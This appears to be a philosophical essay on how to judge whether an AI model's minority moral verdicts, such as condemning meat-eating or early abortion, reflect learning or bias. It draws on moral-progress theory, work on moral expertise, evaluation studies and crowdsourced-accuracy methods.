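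She imagines three people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne shares the rest of your moral and political views. Beth rejects many of them. Clarisse, a psychopath, rejects every moral view you hold. Anne's disagreement should worry you most, because the many views you share give you a basis for finding that you made a mistake. Similarly, a critic who shares A's concern for pigs might give good reasons to distrust what it says about fish. A critic who dismissed every moral view that people or models had absorbed from human culture would have nothing left to judge A by.

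### Why the other side looks biased

People often shorten a debunking argument to the claim that someone is biased. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly says that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too heavy every morning are biased, but scales that read too high one day and too low the next may only be unreliable.

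By this account, whom you consider biased depends partly on what you believe. Suppose a meat-eater and a vegetarian judge Model A without looking at its training. The meat-eater gives a pig a tenth of a human's moral weight, a hen a twentieth and a trout a hundredth, while A gives them a half, a quarter and a tenth. A looks biased in favour of animals to him because its figures are all higher than his, but it looks biased against animals to the vegetarian, whose figures are higher still.

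Kelly argues that it is sometimes rationally required, rather than simply narrow-minded, to conclude that another person is biased, even when you know nothing about how he reached his views. Someone who believes her own answers has to think that a person whose answers always differ from hers in the same direction is departing from the truth in that direction. That person can reason the same way about her, which helps explain why accusations of bias so often lead to counter-accusations.

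But the meat-eater can't then use A's bias as an extra reason to reject its verdicts. He inferred the bias from the verdicts, so he would be counting his disagreement with A twice. He needs evidence that would have troubled him even if A had agreed with him. For example, the developer might have told raters to mark down every defence of farming, however good. A's verdict would then show only what the developer thought about meat.

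### Scrutinising every view in the same way

One part of debunking can be used in both directions. Anyone who looks for the causes of a departure should look just as hard for the causes of the majority's view and of their own. For each view, they should ask whether the cause would have produced it even if it were mistaken, and they should rely as far as possible on premises that both sides accept. Applied to meat and abortion, the rule gives something like this:

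| View | Suspected cause | What a critic has to claim | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: raising animals for meat is wrong | Raters' politics, text by educated Westerners | These people are no better than chance at judging how to treat animals | They know more than most about what animals feel |
| Model B: early abortion is wrong | Religious text, old prejudice about women | Religion is no guide here, or prejudice produced the verdict | Religion is a guide, or concern for the embryo produced the verdict |
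| The public: eating meat is acceptable | Upbringing, the taste of meat | People would accept it even if it were wrong | Old customs contain some wisdom |
| The public: early abortion is acceptable | Convenience, the opinions of friends | People would accept it even if it were wrong | People who have been pregnant know what is at stake |

The observer's own view belongs in the table too, and it is probably the hardest to examine, because people notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. A vegetarian who thinks the public accepts eating meat because people like the taste should ask whether she would have given up meat if all her friends had been pig farmers.

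An observer can scrutinise two views equally and still discount one more than the other. Suppose he estimates that a typical upbringing would lead 95 per cent of people to accept eating meat if it is permissible, and 90 per cent if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so a typical person's acceptance of meat is almost no evidence that eating it is permissible. He also estimates that training like A's would lead to a condemnation 40 per cent of the time if eating meat is wrong and 20 per cent of the time if it isn't, a ratio of 2. He therefore discounts the public's view much more than A's, though he has applied the same test to both. Someone with other estimates could reach the opposite result, and, as with r, it is easy to choose estimates that suit one's opinion of eating meat.

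Self-interest gives a less arbitrary reason for discounting some people's views more than others'. Nearly everyone accepts that people judge leniently what benefits them. Slaveholders, whose moral bias the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has studied, profited from slavery, while most abolitionists gained little by opposing it. The principle therefore counts more against the slaveholders, without assuming that slavery is wrong. On meat, it counts against people who enjoy eating it. On abortion, it may count against people who would find a pregnancy burdensome, and so against the majority more than against B. A vegetarian who uses the principle against the public's view of meat has to let opponents of abortion use it too.

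Even if what caused a person's moral view means that their holding it is no evidence for it, their arguments for it still have to be assessed. If a pig farmer argues for pig farming, his income is a reason not to take his word for the premises, but it isn't a reason to think the argument is bad. The same argument would be no better if it came from someone who earned nothing from pig farming.

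## Judging a moral change by how it came about

The cause of a view can also count in its favour. A man who stops recommending a restaurant because it gave him food poisoning has learned something, unlike a man who stops because a rival restaurant paid him. Anyone can tell the two cases apart without eating there. Some philosophers propose judging moral change in a similar way, counting a change as progress if the process behind it corrected an error. An observer could then recognise progress without first listing the correct moral views.

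### How a later view can defeat an earlier one

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre worked out a version of this idea for science. His essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (2012, first published in 1977) begins with everyday shocks, such as when a man who believes his employers value him highly is suddenly fired. *More about MacIntyre* (2006), a blog post, quotes MacIntyre's view that such a person needs a new story that explains both why he held his old belief and how it misled him. Suppose the man concludes that his boss praised everybody to avoid arguments. This explains both the praise and the firing, while his old belief explained only the praise.

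MacIntyre applies the same reasoning to whole traditions of thought. In the philosopher W. Matthews Grant's summary, people may abandon a tradition for a rival if the rival can explain and overcome the problems that put the tradition in crisis, and is not in such a crisis itself. They don't need a neutral standard to judge between the two, because they can identify the problems by the old tradition's standards and explain them by the new one's.

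*Explanation and Practical Reason* (Taylor, 1989) extends the argument to ethics and distinguishes three forms of it. In the first, the losing side already knows it has a problem. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something moves it, so they couldn't explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. They searched for whatever was pushing it and found nothing. Galileo and his successors held that steady motion needs no pusher, which explained both the cannonball's flight and the failed search. A person can therefore understand more by moving from Aristotle's theory to Galileo's, but nobody can tell a similarly plausible story about moving back.

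In the second form, the losing side meets its own standards but cannot explain the winner's success. Older science aimed to find people's proper place in a meaningful universe, so its defenders could dismiss useful inventions as irrelevant to that aim. But they had also assumed that practical tinkering would never discover much, and they could not explain why it did. Taylor says that neither side would have won a debate held before there were any results.

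The third form directly concerns the step from one view to the other. Taylor imagines Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he vaguely feels that the eldest child deserves more. Once Pete sees that he has been relying on this principle, he can't accept it, and he stops. Because he knows the change came from clearing up a confusion, he is confident that he has improved.

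### The end of public torture, in steps

Taylor's example of a moral change that resembles the scientific one is the decline of gruesome public punishment. In the middle of the eighteenth century, a crowd could watch executioners torture a man to death for parricide. The argument that giving this up was a gain goes roughly as follows:

1. People at the time already thought pain was bad. They did not regard the victim's suffering as irrelevant.
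2. They thought something else outweighed it. Human society mirrored the order of the universe, a terrible crime damaged that order, and only a terrible punishment could undo the damage.
3. Belief in such an order declined, largely because of changes in science that had nothing to do with punishment.
4. Without that belief, the reason for overriding the badness of pain disappears. Supporters of torture should then oppose it by a standard they already accepted.
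5. The argument doesn't run backwards. A modern opponent of torture accepts nothing that would lead her to demand it, unless someone first persuades her of the old picture of the universe.

A supporter of torture could have agreed with the first two steps, and the third is about how the universe works. This makes the argument much fairer to him than telling him that torture is cruel. Step 4 is the weak point, because he may have had other reasons for supporting torture. If he also believed that gruesome punishments deterred murderers, he could have accepted the new cosmology and still supported torture. Taylor accepts that the decline of the old cosmology was only one of several influences, and that some of the others may have been sinister.

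He also claims only that a successful argument of this kind shows one view to be better than another, not that it proves the later view right. A third view may turn out to be better than both. He doesn't think such arguments can settle every dispute, either. He says people today hardly understand what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and that reason may be unable to bridge some differences between cultures.

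### Anderson on the abolition of slavery

Taylor's second form depends on something actually happening that one side can't explain. Elizabeth Anderson studies moral changes of this kind, in which people try out a new arrangement and see how it works. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, which begins with the slave trader John Newton. Though deeply religious, Newton had no scruples about the trade until abolitionists began to challenge it seriously. He looked back on it with horror only after that.

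Newton had a conscience and plenty of time to reflect, so Anderson needs to explain why that wasn't enough. She argues that power distorts moral judgement. A planter in Jamaica made money from slavery, could punish anyone who complained about it, and spent his evenings with other planters. If he had reflected carefully in private, he would probably have found better arguments for what he was already doing.

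She thinks the remedy is for people to challenge the powerful in ways they can't ignore. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how Britain filled with pamphlets, sermons and images about the horrors of the slave trade. Local groups petitioned Parliament, and people of different classes and religions boycotted sugar grown by slaves. A conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the campaign for a time, but activists at home and resistance by enslaved people kept it alive. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, had given readers in London information that planters had no interest in supplying when he published his life story in 1789.

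Abolition then tested some of the planters' claims. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) draws on the pragmatist idea that people can improve moral principles through "experiments in living", in which they adopt a new way of life and see what results. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with free labour after slavery. Anderson argues that such experiments are more likely to correct moral bias when everyone affected helps to design them and interpret the results.

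She counts the change as learning because of how it happened. Contention and experiments with free labour counteract self-interest and hearing only one side, both of which even a planter could recognise as sources of error.

But the campaign's success may have had other causes. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown asks why the British movement against the slave trade began in the late 1780s and not earlier. He argues broadly that the American Revolution and its aftermath created the circumstances for it. If Britons opposed the trade partly to restore their country's reputation after losing the war, some of them were responding to something other than new knowledge about slavery. Anderson could reply that the war explains why people were willing to listen at that time, but that what they heard still came from the campaign. This seems reasonable, but a historian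 would then have to separate the two influences before calling the change learning.

People also had to interpret the results of the experiments. Jamaica's sugar output fell sharply after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own land. A planter could take this as proof that free labour had failed, even though a freed family could see farming their own land as freedom. Anderson stresses that freed people's disputes over the terms of free labour shaped how societies came to understand freedom, and she would let freed people help decide what counts as success. That is sensible, since they had experienced both slavery and free labour, but a planter who thought only sugar mattered would not have agreed to the test.

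### Beings who cannot protest

Critics object that Anderson's account leaves out beings who can't take part. Farm animals can't petition against their treatment or help interpret an experiment in egg production. If moral bias could be corrected only through resistance by its victims, nobody could correct a bias against animals, small children or future generations. Model A's verdict on meat could then never count as learning, however good the case for it.

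Britain passed a law against the cruel treatment of cattle in 1822, eleven years before it abolished slavery. People can evidently extend moral concern without being forced to by those who benefit. This is consistent with *The Quest for Free Labor*, which says that victims' participation makes correction more likely, not that their resistance is necessary. That claim leaves room for advocates to speak for animals, though they may misjudge what animals want, and the animals can't tell them so.

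Another reply is that animals can show preferences without speaking. Hens about to lay an egg will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, and researchers can treat that as a kind of testimony about cages. People could include hens in an experiment in living by changing how the hens are kept and watching what they do.

This reply helps model A much more than model B. A six-week embryo has no preferences to show, so it can't take part even to the extent that a hen can. A supporter of abortion rights may think this is the difference that matters. A defender of B will say that the method assumes the disputed point, because it considers only beings that already want something. Letting advocates speak instead would treat hens and embryos alike, but people would then have to decide which advocates represent someone with a real claim, since many would also speak for old trees.

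### Sauer on circularity

An observer who calls abolition progress judges the past by present standards, which seems bound to flatter the present. Sauer (2023), in *Moral Teleology*, answers that people do this in every field. They also use present standards when they say that modern mathematics or technology is better than older versions, and he asks what other standards they could use.

Sauer adds that present standards did not replace past ones arbitrarily. If a society of chess players woke up as poker players, they would have no good reason to call chess inferior. But suppose chess had worked well for some people and badly for many, and some players protested and asked for rules more like poker's. The society tried a few of these rules, then others, and they suited more people. Neighbouring societies copied them, and only a minority wanted to go back. He thinks moral progress is like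 this second story, in which the later stage grew out of the earlier one through learning and experience. He makes the same point about biology, which developed within a religious view of the world until that view failed by its own standards.

The comparison answers the charge that the choice is arbitrary, but moral regress can have a similar history. Around 900, a church text taught that women who claimed to ride through the night with a pagan goddess were deluded. Over the following centuries, many theologians and judges came to believe in real pacts with the devil, and European courts executed tens of thousands of people for witchcraft. This view also grew out of long-held beliefs in the devil and in harmful magic. Villagers demanded trials, some courts held them, and others copied the practice. Writers could even explain the church's earlier leniency by saying that a new and more dangerous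 sect of witches had since appeared.

Sauer can say that this was not learning, because the evidence came largely from confessions under torture and the women had not flown. That is a good reply, and it doesn't depend on any view about how to punish witches. But it shows that a change must do more than grow out of an earlier view to count as learning. The process must also have removed errors instead of adding them, and historians can identify the errors in the witch trials as factual ones.

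It is harder to judge a moral change by how it came about when the facts aren't in dispute. A medical student may feel horror the first time she cuts into a dead body, then get used to it. Nearly everyone would say she has overcome a reaction that was getting in her way. A new slaughterhouse worker may feel pity for the pigs, then get used to the work. A meat-eater can say he has overcome his sentimentality, while a vegetarian can say the job has made him callous. The student and the worker both changed through the same process, habituation. Whether it corrected an error depends on whether the original feeling was mistaken, and the meat-eater and the vegetarian disagree about whether the worker's pity was.

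Sauer's chess story also contains a moral standard, since he thinks better of poker because it suited more people. Someone who thinks chess is a sacred duty wouldn't care how many people enjoyed it.

### Can a good method be progress in itself?

Taylor and Anderson treat a good process as evidence that the result is an improvement. A more radical view is that a good process can make a result an improvement. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* explains the difference with three kinds of procedure that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished in his theory of justice. Familiar examples make them easier to tell apart:

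- In a perfect procedure, people know what result they want and have a method that guarantees it. If one child cuts a cake and the other chooses first, the slices will be as equal as a greedy child can make them.
- In an imperfect procedure, people also know what result they want, but the method can fail. A criminal trial should convict the guilty, yet it sometimes convicts the innocent.
- In a pure procedure, no separate standard for the result exists. Whoever wins a fair lottery is the rightful winner, and nobody can object that the lottery picked the wrong person.

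On the pure view of moral progress, as in the lottery, the right method settles the matter. A moral change that comes out of it is progress, and there is no further question of whether the change was for the better. This would remove the need for a list of correct views, and no one could disqualify a view because of its origin. According to the paper, a view's origin in a prejudiced upbringing doesn't settle how it will fare in a good discussion.

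The paper considers Philip Kitcher's method, an ideal conversation among equals. Somebody complains about a situation, the others decide whether the complaint is urgent, and they then try out proposals until everyone affected would endorse one. The paper finds a serious difficulty when nobody complains. In a society so thoroughly patriarchal that no woman objects to her position, the subject would never come up. Kitcher recommends that societies review their restrictions from time to time anyway, but the paper argues that the method itself gives no reason to do so. A person can insist on a review only by appealing to a standard outside the conversation, and the view then no longer judges a change purely by how it came about. The same difficulty arises with hens and embryos, which, unlike the women, will never be able to complain.

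The second difficulty is explaining why the outcome should matter morally. If morality's job is to repair failures of altruism, as Kitcher holds, a method that reduces friction between people is useful. But the paper on pure procedure objects that people who try to act morally usually want to do what is right, which is a different aim from avoiding friction. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, makes a similar objection to the pragmatist Richard Rorty. Stokes thinks a theory of progress should let people revise their moral beliefs without feeling less bound by them, and that Rorty's does not. The paper on pure procedure leaves open whether another version of the view could succeed.

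Somebody has to choose the method for deciding what counts as progress. A village might settle moral questions by asking its oldest members, and define progress as whatever they decide. Kitcher's definition has the same form, with a conversation among equals in place of the elders. He could object that the elders ignore the young, but the villagers may think the young ought to be ignored. To show that his method is better, he has to appeal to the value of equality or to the good results of such conversations, and either way he assumes a moral view.

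Some philosophers think they can avoid assuming the disputed moral truth by judging moral theories the way people judge other theories. Lumer (2025), in *Moral progress – criteria and examples*, claims to define moral progress without circularity. He counts better ethical knowledge as one kind of progress and justifies it by general standards of knowledge and by what is prudentially desirable. But his account also treats individual well-being as the only thing with intrinsic moral value, and it gives priority to those who are worse off when moral criteria conflict. Someone who protects embryos out of respect for human life, regardless of the embryos' well-being, would reject this starting point before considering any evidence.

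Despite these objections, some methods are less partisan than others. A method that requires people to check their facts and hear the other side assumes far less than one that requires them to maximise well-being. It is also less informative, because people can use it to judge that a change came about badly but not to decide which view to hold.

### Applying the test to a model

Model A's disagreement with the public isn't itself a change. To apply the test, an observer has to find a change in the model or ask whether a person could get from the majority's view to A's by correcting errors.

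Training changes a model's verdicts, but usually not in the way Taylor has in mind. Suppose a developer rewards a model for condemning meat until it does so reliably. Rewarding it for defending meat would then reverse the change. Galileo's followers could explain problems that the Aristotelians could not, but neither version of the model has to explain anything about the other. The models described earlier gained compassion for animals in one stage of training and lost it in the next, and nothing about the training shows that either change corrected a mistake.

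Training could come closer to correcting an error. A developer might train a model on accurate facts about how pigs live, leave out all opinions about farming, and see whether the model's verdict on farming changed. If it did, and equally detailed facts about tractors didn't change it, the model would have responded to something relevant. The developer should run the same test with facts about embryos, and would have to avoid choosing only facts that favor one side.

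Many models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model first writes that pig farms are acceptable, then writes that it would condemn dog farms and sees no relevant difference, and withdraws its first answer. This looks like what Pete did, but the written steps may not have changed the verdict. A researcher could test this by removing the sentence about dogs, or inserting a plausible difference between dogs and pigs, and letting the model continue. If it reached the same verdict every time, the written reasoning probably didn't produce that verdict.

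She could also compare the two directions. For example, she might start 100 conversations in which the model has accepted eating meat and 100 in which it has condemned it, then give the same arguments for and against in all of them. If 40 of the first group switch and only 5 of the second, the model moves towards condemning meat-eating much more easily than away from it. This asymmetry is real, but raters who rewarded criticism of farming could have caused it. Taylor's asymmetry concerns what each view can explain about the other, which counting how often a model switches doesn't measure.

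People therefore have to read the reasoning to judge whether it corrects an error, and a defender of the majority view is entitled to be one of those readers. Taylor's account of women's rights suggests what might persuade such a defender. Taylor thinks that once people can imagine women having the same status as men, they find it right at first sight, and their objections take the form "yes, but unfortunately". They say, for example, that women are human beings but unfortunately are too weak for men's work, or that the order of nature gives them another role. Opponents of equality then had to defend such claims, and found this increasingly hard.

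Feeling that something is right at first sight doesn't establish much by itself. Taylor says most people probably feel that way about an ideal communist society without a government. The test is whether the objections can be answered. A meat-eater may accept that pigs' suffering is bad, but say that unfortunately people can't be healthy without meat. If model A shows him that many people are healthy without it, his objection fails by his own standard, and he can call the change in his view a correction without first agreeing that eating meat is wrong. He may then prefer to eat only animals that have lived well, which would be an improvement by his own standards even though A doesn't hold that view.

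But the meat-eater may instead say that human pleasures simply matter more than a pig's life. A vegetarian might call this special pleading, like the old excuses about women. The meat-eater can answer that he has always held this principle and that nobody has found an error in it. On abortion, the two sides get stuck even sooner. A defender of model B hears "the embryo is human, but not yet a person" as one more excuse for excluding somebody, while most supporters of abortion rights regard it as the main reason for their view. Taylor himself cites abortion as a dispute in which neither side seems able to convince the other, because each starts from a premise it finds self-evident.

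## Track records and agreement in place of an answer key

When neither side can find an error in the other's argument, people often look at who is making each argument. A patient who can't follow a disagreement between two surgeons can still ask whose patients recover. An observer could likewise check how often models A and B have each been right about other moral questions. That frequency would give a value for r, a reasoner's reliability, without any argument about pigs or embryos.

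### The credentials problem

To check whether a supposed expert gives correct moral advice, a person must already be able to tell which advice is correct, and someone who can do that has little need of an expert. The philosopher Michael Cholbi calls this the credentials problem. It suggests that the people who need a moral expert can't recognise one, though it leaves open whether such experts exist.

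In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath explains why people can't check the reliability of moral experts independently, as they seem able to do with other experts. Anyone can check a weather app by going outside, and people who can't make shoes can still notice when a cobbler's shoes fall apart. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, will disagree about some cases, and no comparable observation shows who is right. People have to use their own moral judgment to decide which of the two is more reliable. The interviewers add that someone with poor moral judgment will pick experts who share it, whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still see who gets lost least often.

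It also matters whether a user trusts model A about facts or about morality. He can look up facts about how pigs live. McGrath is interested in pure moral deference, in which two people share all the facts and one adopts the other's moral verdict. Her example is a man who thinks eating meat is fine but gives it up because his wife says it is immoral. People find this odd, but they wouldn't if he turned left on her word because she has the better sense of direction. Her *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) treats doubts about moral experts as a puzzle for realists, since if there are moral facts, some people should be better than others at finding them. She sees nothing wrong in principle with deferring about morality, but thinks it is hard to know whom to defer to.

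She also calls the contrast with other fields a difference of degree. Many people think that injustice makes a society go badly, so unrest is some evidence of injustice. On a smaller scale, someone could follow the people who take an adviser's advice and see whether their friendships and marriages improve. That might identify a good adviser on how to treat a friend, but it helps much less with A and B. Hens and embryos can't respond to injustice with unrest, and the disagreement is about whether a change in their lives counts as an improvement that matters.

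McGrath suggests another kind of track record. If you and I have often disagreed, and I have usually come to agree with you after more thought or experience, I may reasonably expect to do so again. A user could keep such a record for a model. But a persuasive model could earn the same record by talking him into mistaken views, so he should count only the times he changed his mind without consulting it again.

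Pierson and Gibert try the idea on a larger scale. Jeremy Bentham was ahead of his time on animals and John Stuart Mill on women, and both were utilitarians. McGrath accepts that this counts in favour of utilitarianism, though she would also want to see its rivals' records. She also imagines a utilitarian using the same record to defend killing one healthy patient for organs that would save five. The record includes only successes by present standards, so its value as evidence depends on whether present opinion about animals and women is right.

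Formal qualifications don't solve the problem either. Singer's criteria for a moral expert are sound reasoning, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, relevant facts and time to think. McGrath objects that an attentive undergraduate could meet these criteria after one course, and that professors who meet them as well as anyone still disagree with their colleagues. A and B could probably both meet them. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise but disagree about what it is. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that it is at least partly knowledge of the correct or best moral theory. If so, an observer would have to choose between Singer's theory and Korsgaard's before deciding which of them is an expert.

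### Scoring a model on cases nearly everyone accepts

A more practical idea is to test a model on easy moral questions and, if it does well, trust it on hard ones. The ETHICS benchmark consists largely of questions that its designers considered clear-cut. *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) reports that GPT-4 judged 95 per cent of the benchmark's short stories correctly when asked whether something was ethically acceptable, but only 78 per cent when asked whether the story's author did the right thing. On questions about duties, it scored 76 per cent if it had to get a whole group of related examples right and 92.5 per cent if each example counted separately. A reliability estimate based on these scores would therefore depend on how the questions were worded and how the answers were marked. Newer models may be less sensitive to wording.

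The accepted cases are themselves moral judgments. Suppose an examiner includes every verdict that at least 95 per cent of people accept. In the Pew survey, 96 per cent of American adults saw nothing morally wrong with eating meat. "Eating meat is acceptable" would then be in the answer key, and A would lose a mark for the departure the examiner wanted to assess. The examiner could raise the threshold to 97 per cent, but she would need a reason for choosing that number.

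A fairer examiner would let vegetarians and meat-eaters choose the moral judgments for the test together and keep only those that both accept, such as that it is wrong to beat a dog for fun or to cheat a widow out of her savings. Both sides could still be wrong about some of these, but neither could complain that the answer key assumed the other's view on eating meat.

A model that answers the easy questions correctly may still fail on the hard ones. A forecaster who correctly says every year that January will be colder than July hasn't shown that he can predict rain on Thursday. Suppose one model weighs the interests of everyone affected, while another repeats whatever most people think. If the accepted verdicts are correct, both models will do very well, because popular opinion is right about every question on the test. The models differ only on questions where popular opinion is mistaken,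 and the examiner deliberately left those out.

How much a good score should count depends on how likely the skill is to carry over. Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on the accepted cases, and on a disputed question it is either just as reliable or no better than a coin toss. An observer who thinks the skill has a 50 per cent chance of carrying over should put r at about 0.73 for the disputed question. If he thinks the chance is 10 per cent, he should put it at about 0.55. A vegetarian may think the chance is high because judging cruelty to dogs is good practice for judging pig farms, while a meat-eater may think it is low because the two have little in common. Their estimates then depend on their original disagreement about relevant differences between dogs and pigs.

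A bad score is more useful than a good one, because if a model approves of cheating the widow, both sides of the dispute over meat have a reason to trust its judgment on that dispute less.

Researchers could use a model trained only on old text to study whether skill on settled moral questions carries over to disputed ones. They could score it on questions that people of its period agreed about, and then on questions that were disputed then but that nearly everyone agrees about now, such as whether women should vote. A high score on the first set and a low score on the second would be a reason to doubt that success on easy cases predicts success on hard ones. But the second score assumes that present opinion is right, and skill that carried over to women's suffrage might not carry over to questions about embryos.

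### What ratings of moral advice measure

Some researchers avoid writing an answer key by asking people to rate moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. In a companion study, participants also preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary people, though the differences were small.

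The word "perceived" in the title is an important qualification. An earlier version of the paper, Scientific American reported, claimed that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning." The ratings can't show that. A participant who rates advice as morally correct is comparing it with her own opinion, so the study measures how often GPT-4o gave advice that people recruited online found right. If Appiah had seen something that most of them missed, that could have lowered his rating. An earlier study of the same column, Terwiesch and Meincke's *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (2023), made a more modest claim, about "perceived usefulness", and used three groups of judges, including MBA students.

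Raters may also reward good writing. Aharoni and Fernandes (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, report that American adults who didn't know the source of each answer rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of university undergraduates on nearly every quality, including virtuousness and intelligence. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the high ratings to the model's style. To separate style from content, the same writer could put the students' and the model's points into similar prose before anyone rates them.

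Other studies do use people's judgments as an answer key. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models with 940 people who rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. Both results can be true. If people rate three acts 3, 5 and 7 out of ten and a model rates them 1, 6 and 9, the correlation is 0.99 although the model gets people's rating wrong every time. That is a failure for a model meant to predict public opinion, but it doesn't show whether the third act deserved a 7 or a 9.

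### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

There is a method that estimates how accurate raters are without any answer key. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers. It assumes that each item has a true label, that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer for each true label, and that raters make their mistakes independently of one another. A computer then does roughly the following:

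1. It makes a first guess at the true labels, for example by taking the majority answer for each item.
2. It estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their answers with those guesses.
3. It guesses the labels again and gives more weight to the raters who now look more accurate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This works because accurate raters agree with one another more than careless ones do. Suppose three raters answer many questions of the form "wrong or not wrong?", and each is right 80 per cent of the time. Any two of them are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they agree on 68 per cent. Someone who knew only that each pair agrees 68 per cent of the time could work backwards to an accuracy of 80 per cent.

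The method also works if the raters differ in accuracy. Let a rater's e be twice her accuracy minus 1, so that e is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for perfect accuracy. For any two raters, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 equals the product of their e values. If the first and second raters agree 74 per cent of the time, the first and third 66 per cent, and the second and third 62 per cent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the first rater's e, which is 0.64. Her e is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy 90 per cent. The same steps give 80 per cent for the second rater and 70 per cent for the third.

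But 0.64 has a second square root, −0.8, which would make the first rater right only 10 per cent of the time, the second 20 per cent and the third 30 per cent. In the simpler example, two raters who are each right 20 per cent of the time are both right in 4 per cent of cases and both wrong in 64 per cent, so they again agree in 68 per cent. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the general result that, under mild conditions, three raters are enough to recover everyone's accuracy, but only up to a reshuffling of the labels. With two labels, this means that the pattern of agreement fits equally well if right and wrong are swapped.

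Collecting more answers doesn't show whether the raters are reliable. If 30 per cent of the acts in question are wrong and the raters are right 80 per cent of the time, they will call 38 per cent of the acts wrong. If 70 per cent of the acts are wrong and the raters are right only 20 per cent of the time, they will still call 38 per cent wrong, and every pattern of agreement among them will be the same, however many raters and questions there are.

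Researchers therefore have to add outside information or assumptions. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method on two language models that were sorting programmers' comments into categories. The calculation started from 400 human labels and an initial assumption that the models would be right more often than wrong. This is reasonable for comments about code, because a programmer can read a comment and see what it is about. For moral questions, the human labels would again be an answer key, and assuming that most raters beat chance would be a claim about how well people judge ethics.

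That claim is plausible for moral questions as a whole. Hardly anyone believes that people are usually wrong about whether to steal from a friend or let a child drown. But a rater who is right about 79 of 90 everyday questions and 1 of 10 questions about animals is still right 80 per cent of the time. To use the method on questions about animals, a researcher has to assume that most people do better than chance on them. Model A's defender rejects that assumption, and Model B's defender rejects the same assumption about embryos.

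### One model against the majority

If a researcher assumes that most raters beat chance, they will usually conclude that a lone dissenter is wrong. Suppose three people and model A are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the researcher starts with even odds that eating meat is fine. The three people say it is fine and A labels it wrong. Each person's answer multiplies the odds that it is fine by 4, and A's answer divides them by 4, which leaves odds of 16 to 1. A is then only about 6 per cent likely to be right. To offset the three people's answers, A would need an accuracy of 98.5 per cent. To offset ten, it could be wrong only about once in a million questions.

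The method can favour one rater over a majority. A rater with 95 per cent accuracy who disagrees with two raters at 70 per cent is about 78 per cent likely to be right. But A could only get such a high accuracy estimate by agreeing with the others on most questions, and each departure lowers it. The method treats A and B alike, since both departed from a majority of the same size, but it isn't neutral between a departing model and the public.

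*Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman 2014) describes what this implies for people. McGrath has argued that, on hotly disputed moral questions, we have no more reason to suspect error in others than in ourselves. Sherman replies that if everyone is equally likely to be right, anyone who disagrees with a large majority is probably wrong. He tentatively thinks human cloning is not inherently wrong, but most Americans in a Gallup poll called it wrong. If they were each as likely to be right as he is, he would have to adopt their view and be highly confident in it.

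The result also depends on whom the researcher counts. Sherman discusses another philosopher's suggestion that, if we count the dead, most people have probably found slavery acceptable. He points out that the population has grown enormously since people began to turn against slavery, and that those who left a record of their views often benefited from slavery. These are good answers, but they make the verdict on slavery depend on a headcount, and nobody would think slavery any less wrong if historians discovered several hundred million more ancient slaveholders.

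### Why models are not independent raters

Inferring accuracy from agreement assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and models that learned from the same text don't. So a defender of A can't rely on other models agreeing with it, even if five models from five companies all condemn eating meat.

Suppose each of three models is right 60 per cent of the time. On half of the questions, all three repeat the same popular website, which is also right 60 per cent of the time. On the other half, they answer independently. Each pair agrees on all of the first half and 52 per cent of the second, which makes 76 per cent overall. A researcher who assumed the models were independent would estimate their accuracy at 86 per cent. If the models copied the website every time, he would estimate 100 per cent.

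Real models seem to have a lot in common. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examined 14 models from four families, two from Western developers and two from a Chinese one, and found that they all distinguish moral concerns in ways that match people's judgments. It also cites evidence that training text centred on English can skew models toward the values of Western, educated societies. The models could match people because the five kinds of moral concern really are distinct, or because the models were trained on overlapping text.

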